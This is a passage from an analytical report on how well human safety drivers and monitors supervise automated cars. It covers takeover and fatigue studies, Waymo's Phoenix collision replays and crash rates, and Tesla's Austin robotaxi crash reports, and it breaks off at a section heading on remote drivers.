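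Recordings from real traffic provide much more data than experiments, but under less controlled conditions. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. Each clip shows the road for ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off, along with the car's speed, the driver's actions and the distance to any vehicle ahead. For most of their analysis, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was following its lane or another vehicle, and left out those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

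Drivers often take over such cars without a request, because the car isn't responding as they think it should. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger had often not passed by then. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five.

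This does not mean that most of the takeovers went badly. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the braking rate, and the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the driver avoids a collision by braking harder than

*c*²/(2*s*) = 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 metres per second squared.

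But the time to collision starts to rise immediately only if the driver brakes at more than *c*²/*s*, or 5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at 3.5 will avoid the other vehicle even though the time to collision keeps falling at first. Drivers also tend to take over when a situation is getting worse, so the worst moment often comes afterwards. The finding does show that measurement should continue after the driver first touches the brake.

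Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in about 30% of these, the other vehicle appeared in the recorded sensor data late, incorrectly or not at all. These cases most closely resemble the silent failures that a safety driver has to catch. The cause is uncertain because the recordings do not show everything the manufacturer's own system detected. Across all 323 cases, 40% of the cars came within two seconds of a collision after the driver took over.

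Wang and Zhou also used the data to study what makes people take over. They fitted a model to how drivers brake after taking over, and used it to estimate how a human would have approached the vehicle ahead in the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. This supports the idea that supervisors compare the car's driving with their own and act when the two differ. The effect was modest, and adding this difference to the other measurements only slightly improved the prediction of takeovers.

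These were mostly ordinary drivers, though perhaps unusually keen ones, since many contributed recordings they had made with open-source driving software. A more serious limitation is that every clip contains a takeover, so researchers can use the collection to study how people respond once they notice a problem, but not to estimate how many problems they miss.

### Boredom and fatigue

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and their vigilance declines as they wait. They can also develop passive fatigue, which is tiredness from having too little to do. According to one theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task requires little attention, which would leave a supervisor less prepared when the demands suddenly increase.

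Supervising a car constantly may keep drivers more mentally engaged than waiting for it to request help. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 ordinary drivers on a test track in Stuttgart. Each spent 17 minutes driving by hand, 17 supervising the car as a Level 2 driver would, and 17 riding in the belief that it would request help in good time, as at Level 3. In the Level 3 ride, participants reported less mental effort than in either of the others and more sleepiness than when driving by hand. Their brain recordings from that ride also showed more activity associated with drowsiness, and less associated with mental effort, than those from manual driving.

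The researchers found no difference in mental workload between manual driving and constant supervision of Level 2 automation. This is encouraging for safety drivers, whose job is similar, but the evidence is weak. The participants were new to automation and supervised for only 17 minutes, while some of Uber's safety drivers worked for up to ten hours.

Longer experiments are less encouraging. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work in which participants felt tired after 15 minutes of monitoring an automated car. Other groups showed signs of fatigue in their eyes after 20 and 42 minutes. In an experiment with 60 people, drivers of automated cars showed facial signs of fatigue 5 to 25 minutes earlier than sleep-deprived people who were driving manually. In another experiment, with 12 drivers, participants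 took over less well the more tired they were.

If safety drivers tire as quickly as these volunteers, fatigue will set in long before the break that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends for every two hours of driving. The volunteers may well have tired sooner than safety drivers would, because city streets give a driver more to watch than an empty test track or a simulated country road. But the volunteers took part for only an hour, and watching the same car on much the same streets day after day could tire safety drivers faster.

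Some conversation may help drivers stay alert. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 40 ordinary drivers supervise an automated car for 50 minutes on a closed track. For 25 of them, a voice assistant started a two-minute conversation near the end, with questions such as what they could see around them. The researchers concluded from sleepiness ratings, video and interviews that the assistant helped. But one conversation late in a single drive is little evidence of how well this would work over a working week, and the sleepiness ratings may themselves have woken people up a little.

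In an earlier study by Mahajan and colleagues, a voice agent spoke to drivers every three minutes during a half-hour automated drive. These drivers were less sleepy than those without the agent and had no microsleeps. In a follow-up, drivers with the agent were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. Bier and colleagues found that a trivia game and a human co-driver both delayed fatigue. This gives companies another reason to put two people in a test car, besides having a second observer. Uber's safety drivers worked alone after the company removed the second crew member from its cars in 2017.

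### Do trained staff do better?

Nearly all of these participants were ordinary licence holders, and many had never used an automated car. Safety drivers should take over faster because of how companies select, train and instruct them.

The best evidence that safety drivers take over faster comes from Favarò and colleagues (2019), who collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculated that the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of the people at the wheel were presumably trained test drivers, but training is only one possible reason for the difference.

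The studies also measure different things. In the track experiment by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, drivers could regain control by putting their hands on the wheel, which takes less time than the deliberate steering or braking that many simulator studies require. The same researchers cite an earlier experiment in real traffic in which drivers needed less than a second to take over, compared with 2 to 3.5 seconds in most simulator studies. Real danger may also make people more attentive, whatever their training.

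Manufacturers' figures for takeover time have further weaknesses. A silent failure has no obvious point at which to start timing. If a company starts when the driver first seems to notice something, the figure excludes the time taken to notice, which is the hardest part. The figures also omit failures that the driver missed completely, because there was no takeover to time. The overall average is so close to the fastest manufacturer's that most of the cases must have come from the quicker fleets.

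If a car is travelling at 34 mph and a pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead, the safety driver may have only 1.5 seconds to respond once they can see that the car isn't braking. A driver who needs 1.14 seconds would stop in time, with about a third of a second to spare, but one who needs 2.72 seconds would not. Training could therefore save a life in such a case, but a trained driver who was a little slower than average would still hit the pedestrian.

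Alert, trained safety drivers probably respond faster than the simulator results suggest. But safety drivers probably also fail to pay attention more often, because volunteers in a laboratory know that something is about to happen, while a safety driver on a familiar route, like the one in Tempe, has good reason to expect another uneventful trip.

### Cameras that watch the driver

A company can try to measure drivers' attention if training cannot guarantee it. Most systems use a cabin camera to track the driver's eyes, eyelids or head, and sound an alarm when the driver looks away for too long or seems sleepy. These cameras are well suited to catching long, repeated glances away, like those in the Tempe video.

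Cameras are less dependable than they may seem in a demonstration. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that detected fatigue from eye closure 97.8% of the time, but it was tested on only four people. When they wore glasses, the rate fell to 84.8%. Poor light, movement and sunglasses can also cause errors. In Zhou and colleagues' own simulator study at Ford, 20 people supervised an automated car for about an hour while goggles tracked their eyelids. Because no one would wear such goggles every day, the researchers looked for substitute measures, such as heart rate, breathing and posture.

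The system that Gerling Konrad and colleagues tested in Sydney measures only how far the head turns to the left or right, so it could easily miss a driver who faces forward and looks down at a phone. It also checks only whether the driver has looked towards objects up to 15 metres ahead. That may be enough at a slow junction, but at 34 mph a car needs the whole 15 metres to stop, so a driver who first looks at a pedestrian at that distance is too late. The researchers say the system is not meant to detect fatigue or drowsiness.

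Even a perfect camera would measure only where people look, not whether they are ready to act. The participants who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle would have passed any test of gaze direction. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals could measure some of that readiness. Liang and colleagues rate a driver's physical readiness as a well-established predictor of takeover time, but describe the evidence on visual attention as still emerging. A company could use such sensors to check whether its safety drivers keep a foot over the brake.

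Drivers' ratings of their own performance are probably a poor substitute for measuring it. In an experiment by Azimi and colleagues, people who had just done a memory task rated the takeover as less demanding and their own performance as better than people without a task did, but their driving was not noticeably better.

Driver-monitoring cameras seem most useful for preventing the worst lapses, and companies have little excuse for not using them. Supervisors can also use them to decide when to end a shift early, as part of a wider fatigue programme like Waymo's. But a safety driver who doesn't set off the alarm could still miss a failure that comes without warning.

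### Can a better system make testing more dangerous?

Automation complacency raises an awkward possibility: a test fleet might become more dangerous as its software improves. The safety researchers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk make this argument by multiplying the failure rate of the ADS by the share of failures that the supervisor misses. Gerling Konrad and colleagues, who draw on it, add that human performance does not change in proportion to the failure rate. The following numbers are invented, and they assume that every missed failure causes a crash:

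| | Early software | Later software |
|---|---|---|
| ADS failures | 1 per 100 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Share that the supervisor misses | 0.1% | 20% |
| Crashes | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 50,000 miles |

The later software fails a hundredth as often, but the supervisor is two hundred times as likely to miss a failure, so crashes become twice as frequent. If the supervisor missed 10% of the later failures, the crash rate would stay the same, and if they missed a smaller share, testing would become safer.

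The argument has a limit. If the early supervisor misses 0.1% of failures, a later one who misses all of them is a thousand times worse, and no supervisor can do worse than that. Once the ADS fails less than once in 100,000 miles, the car is safer than it was at the start, even if the supervisor is asleep. The dangerous period is before then, when the ADS has become reliable enough that the supervisor stops paying attention but the car still needs supervision.

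Much also depends on how good the supervisor was at the start. If the early supervisor misses 5% of failures, a later one can be at most twenty times worse, so a hundredfold improvement in the software will reduce crashes whatever the supervisor does. The steep increase in the invented example is possible only because it starts with a supervisor who catches 999 failures out of 1,000, which seems optimistic for anyone who has to watch a car for hours.

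Good evidence shows that attention declines as people get used to a car that rarely fails, but none of these experiments can establish whether misses rise as steeply as in the example. In the simulator study with 57 drivers, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session, or within about a mile at 100 km/h. A safety driver who averages 20 mph would meet a failure about every five hours with the early software. With the later software, a failure would come once in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, which is longer than any laboratory can keep volunteers waiting.

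Very low miss rates are also hard to prove. A company would need to see its drivers catch about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 1,000. At one failure every 10,000 miles, that would take 30 million miles. A few dozen failures would probably be enough to reveal a much higher miss rate, such as 20%.

Supervisors could also miss a larger share of failures without becoming more complacent. Engineers may find it easiest to fix common, slow errors, which supervisors also catch most easily. The remaining failures would then be rarer but more sudden, and harder for even a perfectly alert person to catch. Gerling Konrad and colleagues therefore want a company's safety case to consider what kinds of failure to expect and whether a human can realistically deal with them.

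Companies could learn more from their own records than researchers can from simulators. Most failures that safety drivers miss presumably do no harm, because a pedestrian steps back or another driver brakes. If a company searched its logs for these cases as well as for takeovers, it could estimate what share of failures its drivers miss and whether that share grows as the software improves.

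## Waymo's Phoenix test fleet: the collisions its operators prevented

In the autumn of 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, let some Google employees commute in its cars. The software could keep a car in its lane on the freeway, and the team wanted to know what people who hadn't built it thought of it. After two hours of training, the volunteers drove a Lexus onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew cameras were recording them.

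The volunteers said the car made their commutes less tiring, but the recordings worried the team. One man, travelling at 65 mph, turned to search the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Other volunteers had microsleeps, and some slept at the wheel for long periods. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point during the trial, as Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022) report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, the company's guide to keeping safety drivers alert.

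The volunteers behaved incautiously in 66% of drives longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of drives under 15 minutes. Longer drives leave more time for a lapse, but that probably explains only part of the gap. If the risk had stayed at 11% in every 15 minutes, the risk over an hour-long drive would have been 37%. The volunteers therefore seem to have become more careless as a drive went on. Neither account gives the number of volunteers, so the percentages may come from a small group.

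The team considered features that would keep drivers engaged, but was discouraged by research in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and by a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. It decided instead to build cars that would never need their users to take over, partly because they could also carry people who cannot drive. Waymo's chief executive said that the company had stopped developing features that relied on drivers to take control in dangerous situations (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*).

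This decision solved the problem for Waymo's customers but not for its test fleet. While the software was unfinished, someone still had to supervise it, which the volunteers had done badly.

### How Waymo keeps its safety drivers alert

Waymo calls its safety drivers "autonomous specialists", and partner companies employ them. Schwall and colleagues write that Waymo's operators have good driving records, train in defensive driving, follow strict rules on handheld devices and are continually monitored for drowsiness. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a fatigue programme already in place. The 2022 framework is far more detailed but consists largely of recommendations, so it is better evidence of what Waymo thinks works than of what happened in every test car, especially in 2019.

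Under the framework, new specialists train in a classroom and on a closed course, then work on public roads with a second specialist beside them. They may work alone only after an assessment, and only with certain software versions. Specialists who are often drowsy get another assessment and more support before they work alone.

After Tempe, Uber went back to putting two people in each car, but Waymo's experience suggests that a colleague is a poor defence against fatigue. The second person cannot see the driver's face properly from the next seat. Specialists told Waymo that they were reluctant to report a colleague they felt close to, and took pride in not looking tired in front of each other. They timed their breaks to suit each other, and some assumed they were fine until the other person said otherwise. A second person may therefore do more to prevent deliberate distraction, as in Tempe,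 than to prevent drowsiness.

Waymo therefore recommends monitoring the driver from outside the car as well. If a cabin camera detects fatigue or distraction, the system can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It can also send live video to remote staff, several of whom independently rate the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale. A driver whose eyelids close for two seconds or more is rated "very drowsy". At 34 mph, the car travels 30 metres in two seconds. The raters periodically check the other drivers too, without knowing which videos the system has flagged, so that alarms do not bias their ratings. A supervisor can then suggest a break or send someone to fetch the driver and the car.

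Other measures are meant to keep specialists from getting that tired. If a specialist hasn't interacted with the car for some time or distance, the system may ask about the current driving conditions, and the specialist answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the specialist misses the question, the system asks another, and a second miss can bring in support staff. Unlike the tasks on Uber's tablet, the questions are spoken, and specialists can ignore them when they need to concentrate. The questions help only briefly, so the system has to keep asking them.

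Specialists also rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume work, and a rating of six or more is a signal to consider a break. Waymo advises employers not to use these ratings to judge performance, because people would then claim to be more alert than they are. It also recommends that when shift times change, they move later rather than earlier, which is easier on sleep, and that tired staff be given tasks off the road.

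The framework contains twenty measures, but no figures for how many missed hazards or crashes they prevent. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that most research on such measures comes from other kinds of work. They also warn against industry guidance that allows less specialised training for people who test late-stage prototypes, since complacency may be a greater risk at that stage.

### Replaying the takeovers

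In their 2020 study of Waymo's Phoenix fleet, Schwall and colleagues tried to work out what would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over. They started with the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of disengagement, along with its sensor recordings. They ran the software from that point to find out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. They used the version that was on the car at the time, because engineers had already used these events to improve later versions.

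The researchers next checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with another road user's recorded position. An overlap does not prove that the two would have collided, because the other road user was reacting to what the safety driver did. For example, if a safety driver overrides an ADS that is slowing for a pedestrian, the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the simulated Waymo slows down and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

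If there was an overlap, the researchers replaced the recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions. In the model, a person notices something unexpected, reacts after a delay, and brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated its models on records of real collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for road users such as lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

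If the simulated paths still met, the researchers graded the collision by what was involved, the speed and the angle of impact. The grades ran from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. Within S1, the researchers separated the collisions severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle.

Only 29 disengagements, less than 0.1% of the total, led to a simulated contact. The safety drivers must therefore have disengaged the ADS more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles, mostly for reasons unrelated to danger. Google had earlier used a narrower count. Fortune (2016) reported that, of 69 takeovers for safety reasons, simulation suggested 13, or 19%, had prevented a contact. The two percentages differ so much at least partly because the company counted different things, so neither is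 much use for measuring how good the safety drivers were.

### How many contacts they prevented

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. They had 20 contacts with other road users, 19 of them with a safety driver on board. In another 27 cases, the safety driver took over and avoided a contact that occurred when Waymo simulated the event without the takeover.

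Schwall and colleagues present these 47 events as 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The difference arises because two of the actual contacts came after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. The researchers classed these two by their simulated outcome. That makes sense for judging the ADS, but the safety drivers did not prevent those two contacts, so an estimate of what they prevented has to count them as actual:

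- with safety drivers: 19 / 6.1 ≈ 3.1 contacts per million miles
- without their interventions: (19 + 27) / 6.1 ≈ 7.5 contacts per million miles
- reduction: 27 / 46 ≈ 59%

Using the 18 and 29 directly, without the one driverless collision, would give 17 contacts instead of 46 and a reduction of 63%.

Many of these contacts were trivial. They include touches at less than 2 mph and a pedestrian who walked into a stationary car. Thirty of the 47 events were in the lowest severity class, S0, and none reached S2 or S3. But the safety drivers seem to have helped most with the more serious events. Of the 16 S1 contacts in supervised driving, 13 occurred only in simulation, so the safety driver either prevented the contact or made it milder.

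### The kinds of collision they prevented

The types of contact show where a safety driver made a difference:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (vehicles crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the Waymo | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

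As in Uber's fleet, most of the actual contacts were collisions from behind, which a safety driver can rarely prevent. Angled and sideswipe collisions made up 23 of the 29 simulated contacts but only two of the actual ones. A safety driver can often see these coming and brake, steer away or let the other vehicle go first. Excluding the 13 supervised cars that were hit from behind, the safety drivers prevented 27 of the remaining 33 contacts, or about 82%.

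Four of the simulated angled collisions look like the slow, visible errors that safety drivers are best placed to correct. In each case, the Waymo was slowing to turn right with its signal on, where the right lane was splitting or had just merged with another. A driver behind tried to pass on the right. The ADS would have turned into that vehicle's path, but the safety driver took over. Schwall and colleagues emphasise the other driver's attempt to pass, but a careful human would have checked the mirror and waited.

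In the other ten, another driver failed to give way to a Waymo that was going straight. The ADS often detected the danger, but too late to avoid a collision. In the replay of one event, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the Waymo braked from 44 to 31 mph before the two collided. In another replay, a vehicle came out of a driveway hidden from the Waymo, which slowed by 23 mph and began to swerve but still hit it.

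The eight most severe events in the study were all serious enough to set off airbags. Three were actual collisions. In two, a vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, once at 57 mph in a 35 mph zone, and in the third, a driver ran a red light. The other five were simulated collisions with the tractor-trailer, two vehicles leaving driveways, one turning left across the Waymo's path and one driving the wrong way at night. In the wrong-way simulation, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the oncoming car hit it at 29 mph. The safety driver presumably avoided the collision by steering out of the way.

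A safety driver can prevent a collision even when the ADS has not made an obvious mistake, by reacting earlier or choosing a better manoeuvre. The software would have been at fault in ten of the 13 contacts prevented in Google's earlier set, whereas nearly all the Phoenix events involved a mistake or traffic violation by somebody else. This may mean that the software had improved enough for safety drivers to spend less effort correcting it and more on preventing collisions caused by other people. But the comparison is limited because the company assigned the blame in both sets and the cars drove in different places.

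### How far to trust the estimate

The 59% reduction is a rough figure even if every replay is accurate. With only 46 contacts, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 72%. The 46 also includes all 19 actual contacts, on the assumption that they would have happened without a safety driver. If a needless takeover caused any of them, the true benefit was smaller.

Waymo also produced the data, the software and the proprietary models of human reactions. An outsider can check the arithmetic and the descriptions of the events, but cannot easily repeat the replays. The company did include details that a purely promotional study might have left out, such as every minor touch and the four right turns.

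The models also give each road user just one reaction, although real people vary. If a model driver brakes after one second and stops just short of the Waymo, the study records no contact, but a driver who was looking at the radio might have hit it. If one in every 1,000 of the disengagements without a simulated contact really carried a 10% risk of one, then with at least 29,000 disengagements, that would add about three prevented contacts to the 27. The count of 27 could also be too high, since some of the people in those simulated contacts might have swerved in time. For example, the researchers assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to react at all.

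Like the manufacturers' takeover times, the replays leave out hazards that the safety driver missed, because each replay begins with a disengagement. A missed hazard is counted only if it led to an actual contact. The 82% figure is therefore the share of contacts that safety drivers prevented, and the share of dangerous mistakes they noticed could be much lower.

Schwall and colleagues expected their safety drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers because safety drivers can give the road their full attention. Two of them, Favarò and Victor, later acknowledged in the fatigue framework they helped write that even trained people can become complacent. The Phoenix result may well be right for selected and monitored staff on roads of up to 45 mph in 2019, but a company with weaker supervision might not get the same benefit.

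### One driverless collision

The only driverless collision in the Phoenix data happened in September 2020, when another vehicle hit a Waymo that was slowing down from behind. One collision in 65,000 miles is about 15 per million miles, roughly five times the supervised rate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 86 per million miles, so the driverless cars could have been much safer or far more dangerous than the supervised ones.

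If the driverless cars had been as safe as the supervised ones, they would still have had an 18% chance of at least one contact in 65,000 miles. The replays suggest a rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles without intervention, which would have made the chance 39%. The collision is therefore unsurprising under either assumption.

Schwall and colleagues also extended the driverless period through the end of September to include this collision. That was honest, but it makes the rate look higher than it would over a period fixed in advance.

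### The driverless record since 2020

Waymo's driverless mileage has since grown far larger. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) covered the first million miles and found no reported injuries. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles. The total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet drives 65,000 miles in about three hours.

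Waymo gives the following crash rates for its driverless cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Driverless Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

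Waymo takes the human rates from police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. A driverless car also has one fewer person on board who could be hurt, but that cannot explain the similar drop in crashes in which airbags deployed.

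The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 81% for injury crashes, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). IIHS also warned that the federal data are not good enough to monitor driverless fleets continuously as they expand.

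Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than the average human driver is not enough, because that average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo says it cannot easily compare its cars with sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers the objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models, compared with 92% fewer than drivers in general. However, new cars have better safety features, and their drivers may still be drunk or tired.

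Andrew Miller, in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects Impact NYC's claim that Waymos have a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire cars. Waymo's own figures imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles. That rate is well below Waymo's benchmark, but three crashes are too few to compare fleets precisely. New York's streets also differ from those where Waymo built its record. Deaths alone are too rare for Waymo to draw a statistical conclusion.

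Outside researchers could do more of this work, since Waymo publishes its mileage and crash lists. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's safety record but concedes that some of the analysis would be more credible if a third party did it.

To measure what a safety driver would add to a Waymo today, researchers would need to compare supervised and driverless cars running the same software on the same streets, or run new replays of recent takeovers. Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not measure this. The published record also combines many software versions, although recent ones count the most because mileage has grown rapidly.

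Waymo's driverless record suggests an upper limit on how many injury crashes safety drivers could prevent. The cars have had about 182 injury crashes, 88 of them front-to-rear collisions. If safety drivers could prevent every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones, they would prevent one for every 2.9 million miles. A safety driver averaging 20 mph for 2,000 hours a year would need about 70 years to cover that distance. In practice, safety drivers would miss some hazards and might cause a few crashes by taking over needlessly, though they could also move a stalled car.

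This limit applies to driving like that on record, on surface streets that Waymo had already judged its cars ready to handle alone. With untested software or in an unfamiliar city, the ADS may make many more mistakes, and a safety driver could prevent crashes far more often.

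## Tesla's Austin robotaxis: a monitor in the passenger seat

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Like Waymo in Phoenix, it began with an employee in every car. On most Tesla trips, however, the employee was a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but not drive it.

The service started with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). They were ordinary Model Ys, and only invited riders could use them at first. Within weeks, videos showed the cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, and NHTSA contacted Tesla about them, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

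In Austin, the employee normally sat in the front passenger seat, TechSpot reported. When Tesla added highways in September 2025, it moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips that used them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the employee always sits at the wheel because California requires a safety driver. Tesla leaves the miles driven there out of its driverless total, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

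Tesla tested cars without a monitor in December 2025 and began offering rides in "a few" of them in January, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that in March only one such car was running at a time, in a small part of Austin. *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that unmonitored rides began in Dallas in April and that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by 20 August.

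The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). By then Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas, though Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. On 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but this total may include supervised driving, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

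### What a monitor can stop

There is little public information about the monitor's controls. In October 2025, Electrek described a monitor "with a finger on a kill switch", ready to stop the car at any time. How far the car travels after the monitor presses the switch depends on how hard it brakes. From 30 mph, a car that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared stops in 12 metres, while one that brakes at 3 needs 30 metres. A safety driver can choose how hard to brake, but a monitor can't, because engineers programmed the braking in advance.

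Stopping the car doesn't protect it from a vehicle coming from behind. It is also a poor response when the only way to avoid a crash is to steer, as Waymo's safety driver in Phoenix presumably did when a car approached on the wrong side of the road. A Model Y still has a steering wheel and pedals, so a monitor could move to the driver's seat and drive, but only once the car has stopped.

The passenger seat also makes some hazards harder to see. In American cars it is on the right, so the monitor is far from the left-hand mirror and cannot easily judge a narrow gap on the left. When the car reverses, the monitor has to turn round or look at a screen.

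### The 17 crashes

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve an ADS. Tesla filed its reports, but for nearly a year it withheld every description as confidential business information, and argued that publication would cause it financial harm. In May 2026, it released the descriptions of 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* goes through them one by one. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, gives fuller versions and sorts them by cause:

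| Cause | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user struck the Tesla | 8 | 0 to 6 mph |
| The Tesla touched something while the ADS was driving | 7 | 1 to 27 mph |
| The Tesla hit something while a remote employee was driving | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |

In six of the eight crashes in the first row, the Tesla was stationary. Four of these were rear-end collisions, one of them with a motor scooter. In the other two, a bicycle taxi clipped the Tesla's mirror and a city bus scraped its side while turning. The remaining two crashes involved an SUV that hit a Tesla creeping forward at 2 mph and a car that reversed into a Tesla in a car park. As with the Waymo and Uber fleets, someone on board could have done little to prevent most of these crashes.

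A monitor had a better chance of preventing the seven contacts that occurred while the ADS was driving. The last column of this table is only a judgment based on the short descriptions:

| What the Tesla touched | Speed | Would a prompt stop have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Metal chain at a car park entrance | 6 mph | Probably, if the monitor could see the chain |
| Trailer hitch sticking out into the street | 18 mph | Perhaps, but the gap was hard to judge |
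| Parked tow truck, with the left mirror | 4 mph | Yes, but the gap was on the far side from the monitor |
| Wooden pole, while reversing | 1 mph | Yes, but the pole was behind the monitor |
| Kerb, while reversing into a parking space | 2 mph | Yes, but the kerb was behind the monitor |
| Dog that ran into a junction | 27 mph | Doubtful, since the car was already slowing and steering away |
| Kerb, after a puncture | 17 mph | Doubtful, since the car was already pulling over |

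The first five look like errors by the ADS. They happened at low speed, and most would have left an alert person plenty of time to react. At 6 mph, a car that brakes hard stops in about half a metre, so a monitor who saw the chain from five metres away would have had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. More likely, the monitors couldn't see the hazard well or expected the car to clear it. A safety driver would have had a better view of the tow truck, though human drivers also scrape mirrors and reverse into poles.

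Monitors failed to prevent these five crashes, so the crashes can show what monitors miss but not how many other crashes monitors prevented.

All 17 descriptions mention a monitor on board, but none specifies which seat the monitor was in or mentions a monitor ordering the car to stop. The only action they record is asking for remote help, which monitors did before both remote-driving crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor behind the wheel in those two crashes, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts the monitor in the passenger seat. The second account is more plausible, because both cars were on ordinary streets and a monitor behind the wheel would have had little need for someone else to drive.

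The reports list only two injuries, both to monitors. One monitor was in the car that the SUV hit from behind and later sought medical attention for pain. The other was hurt when a remote driver drove the car into a fence.

### How a remote driver added a new source of error

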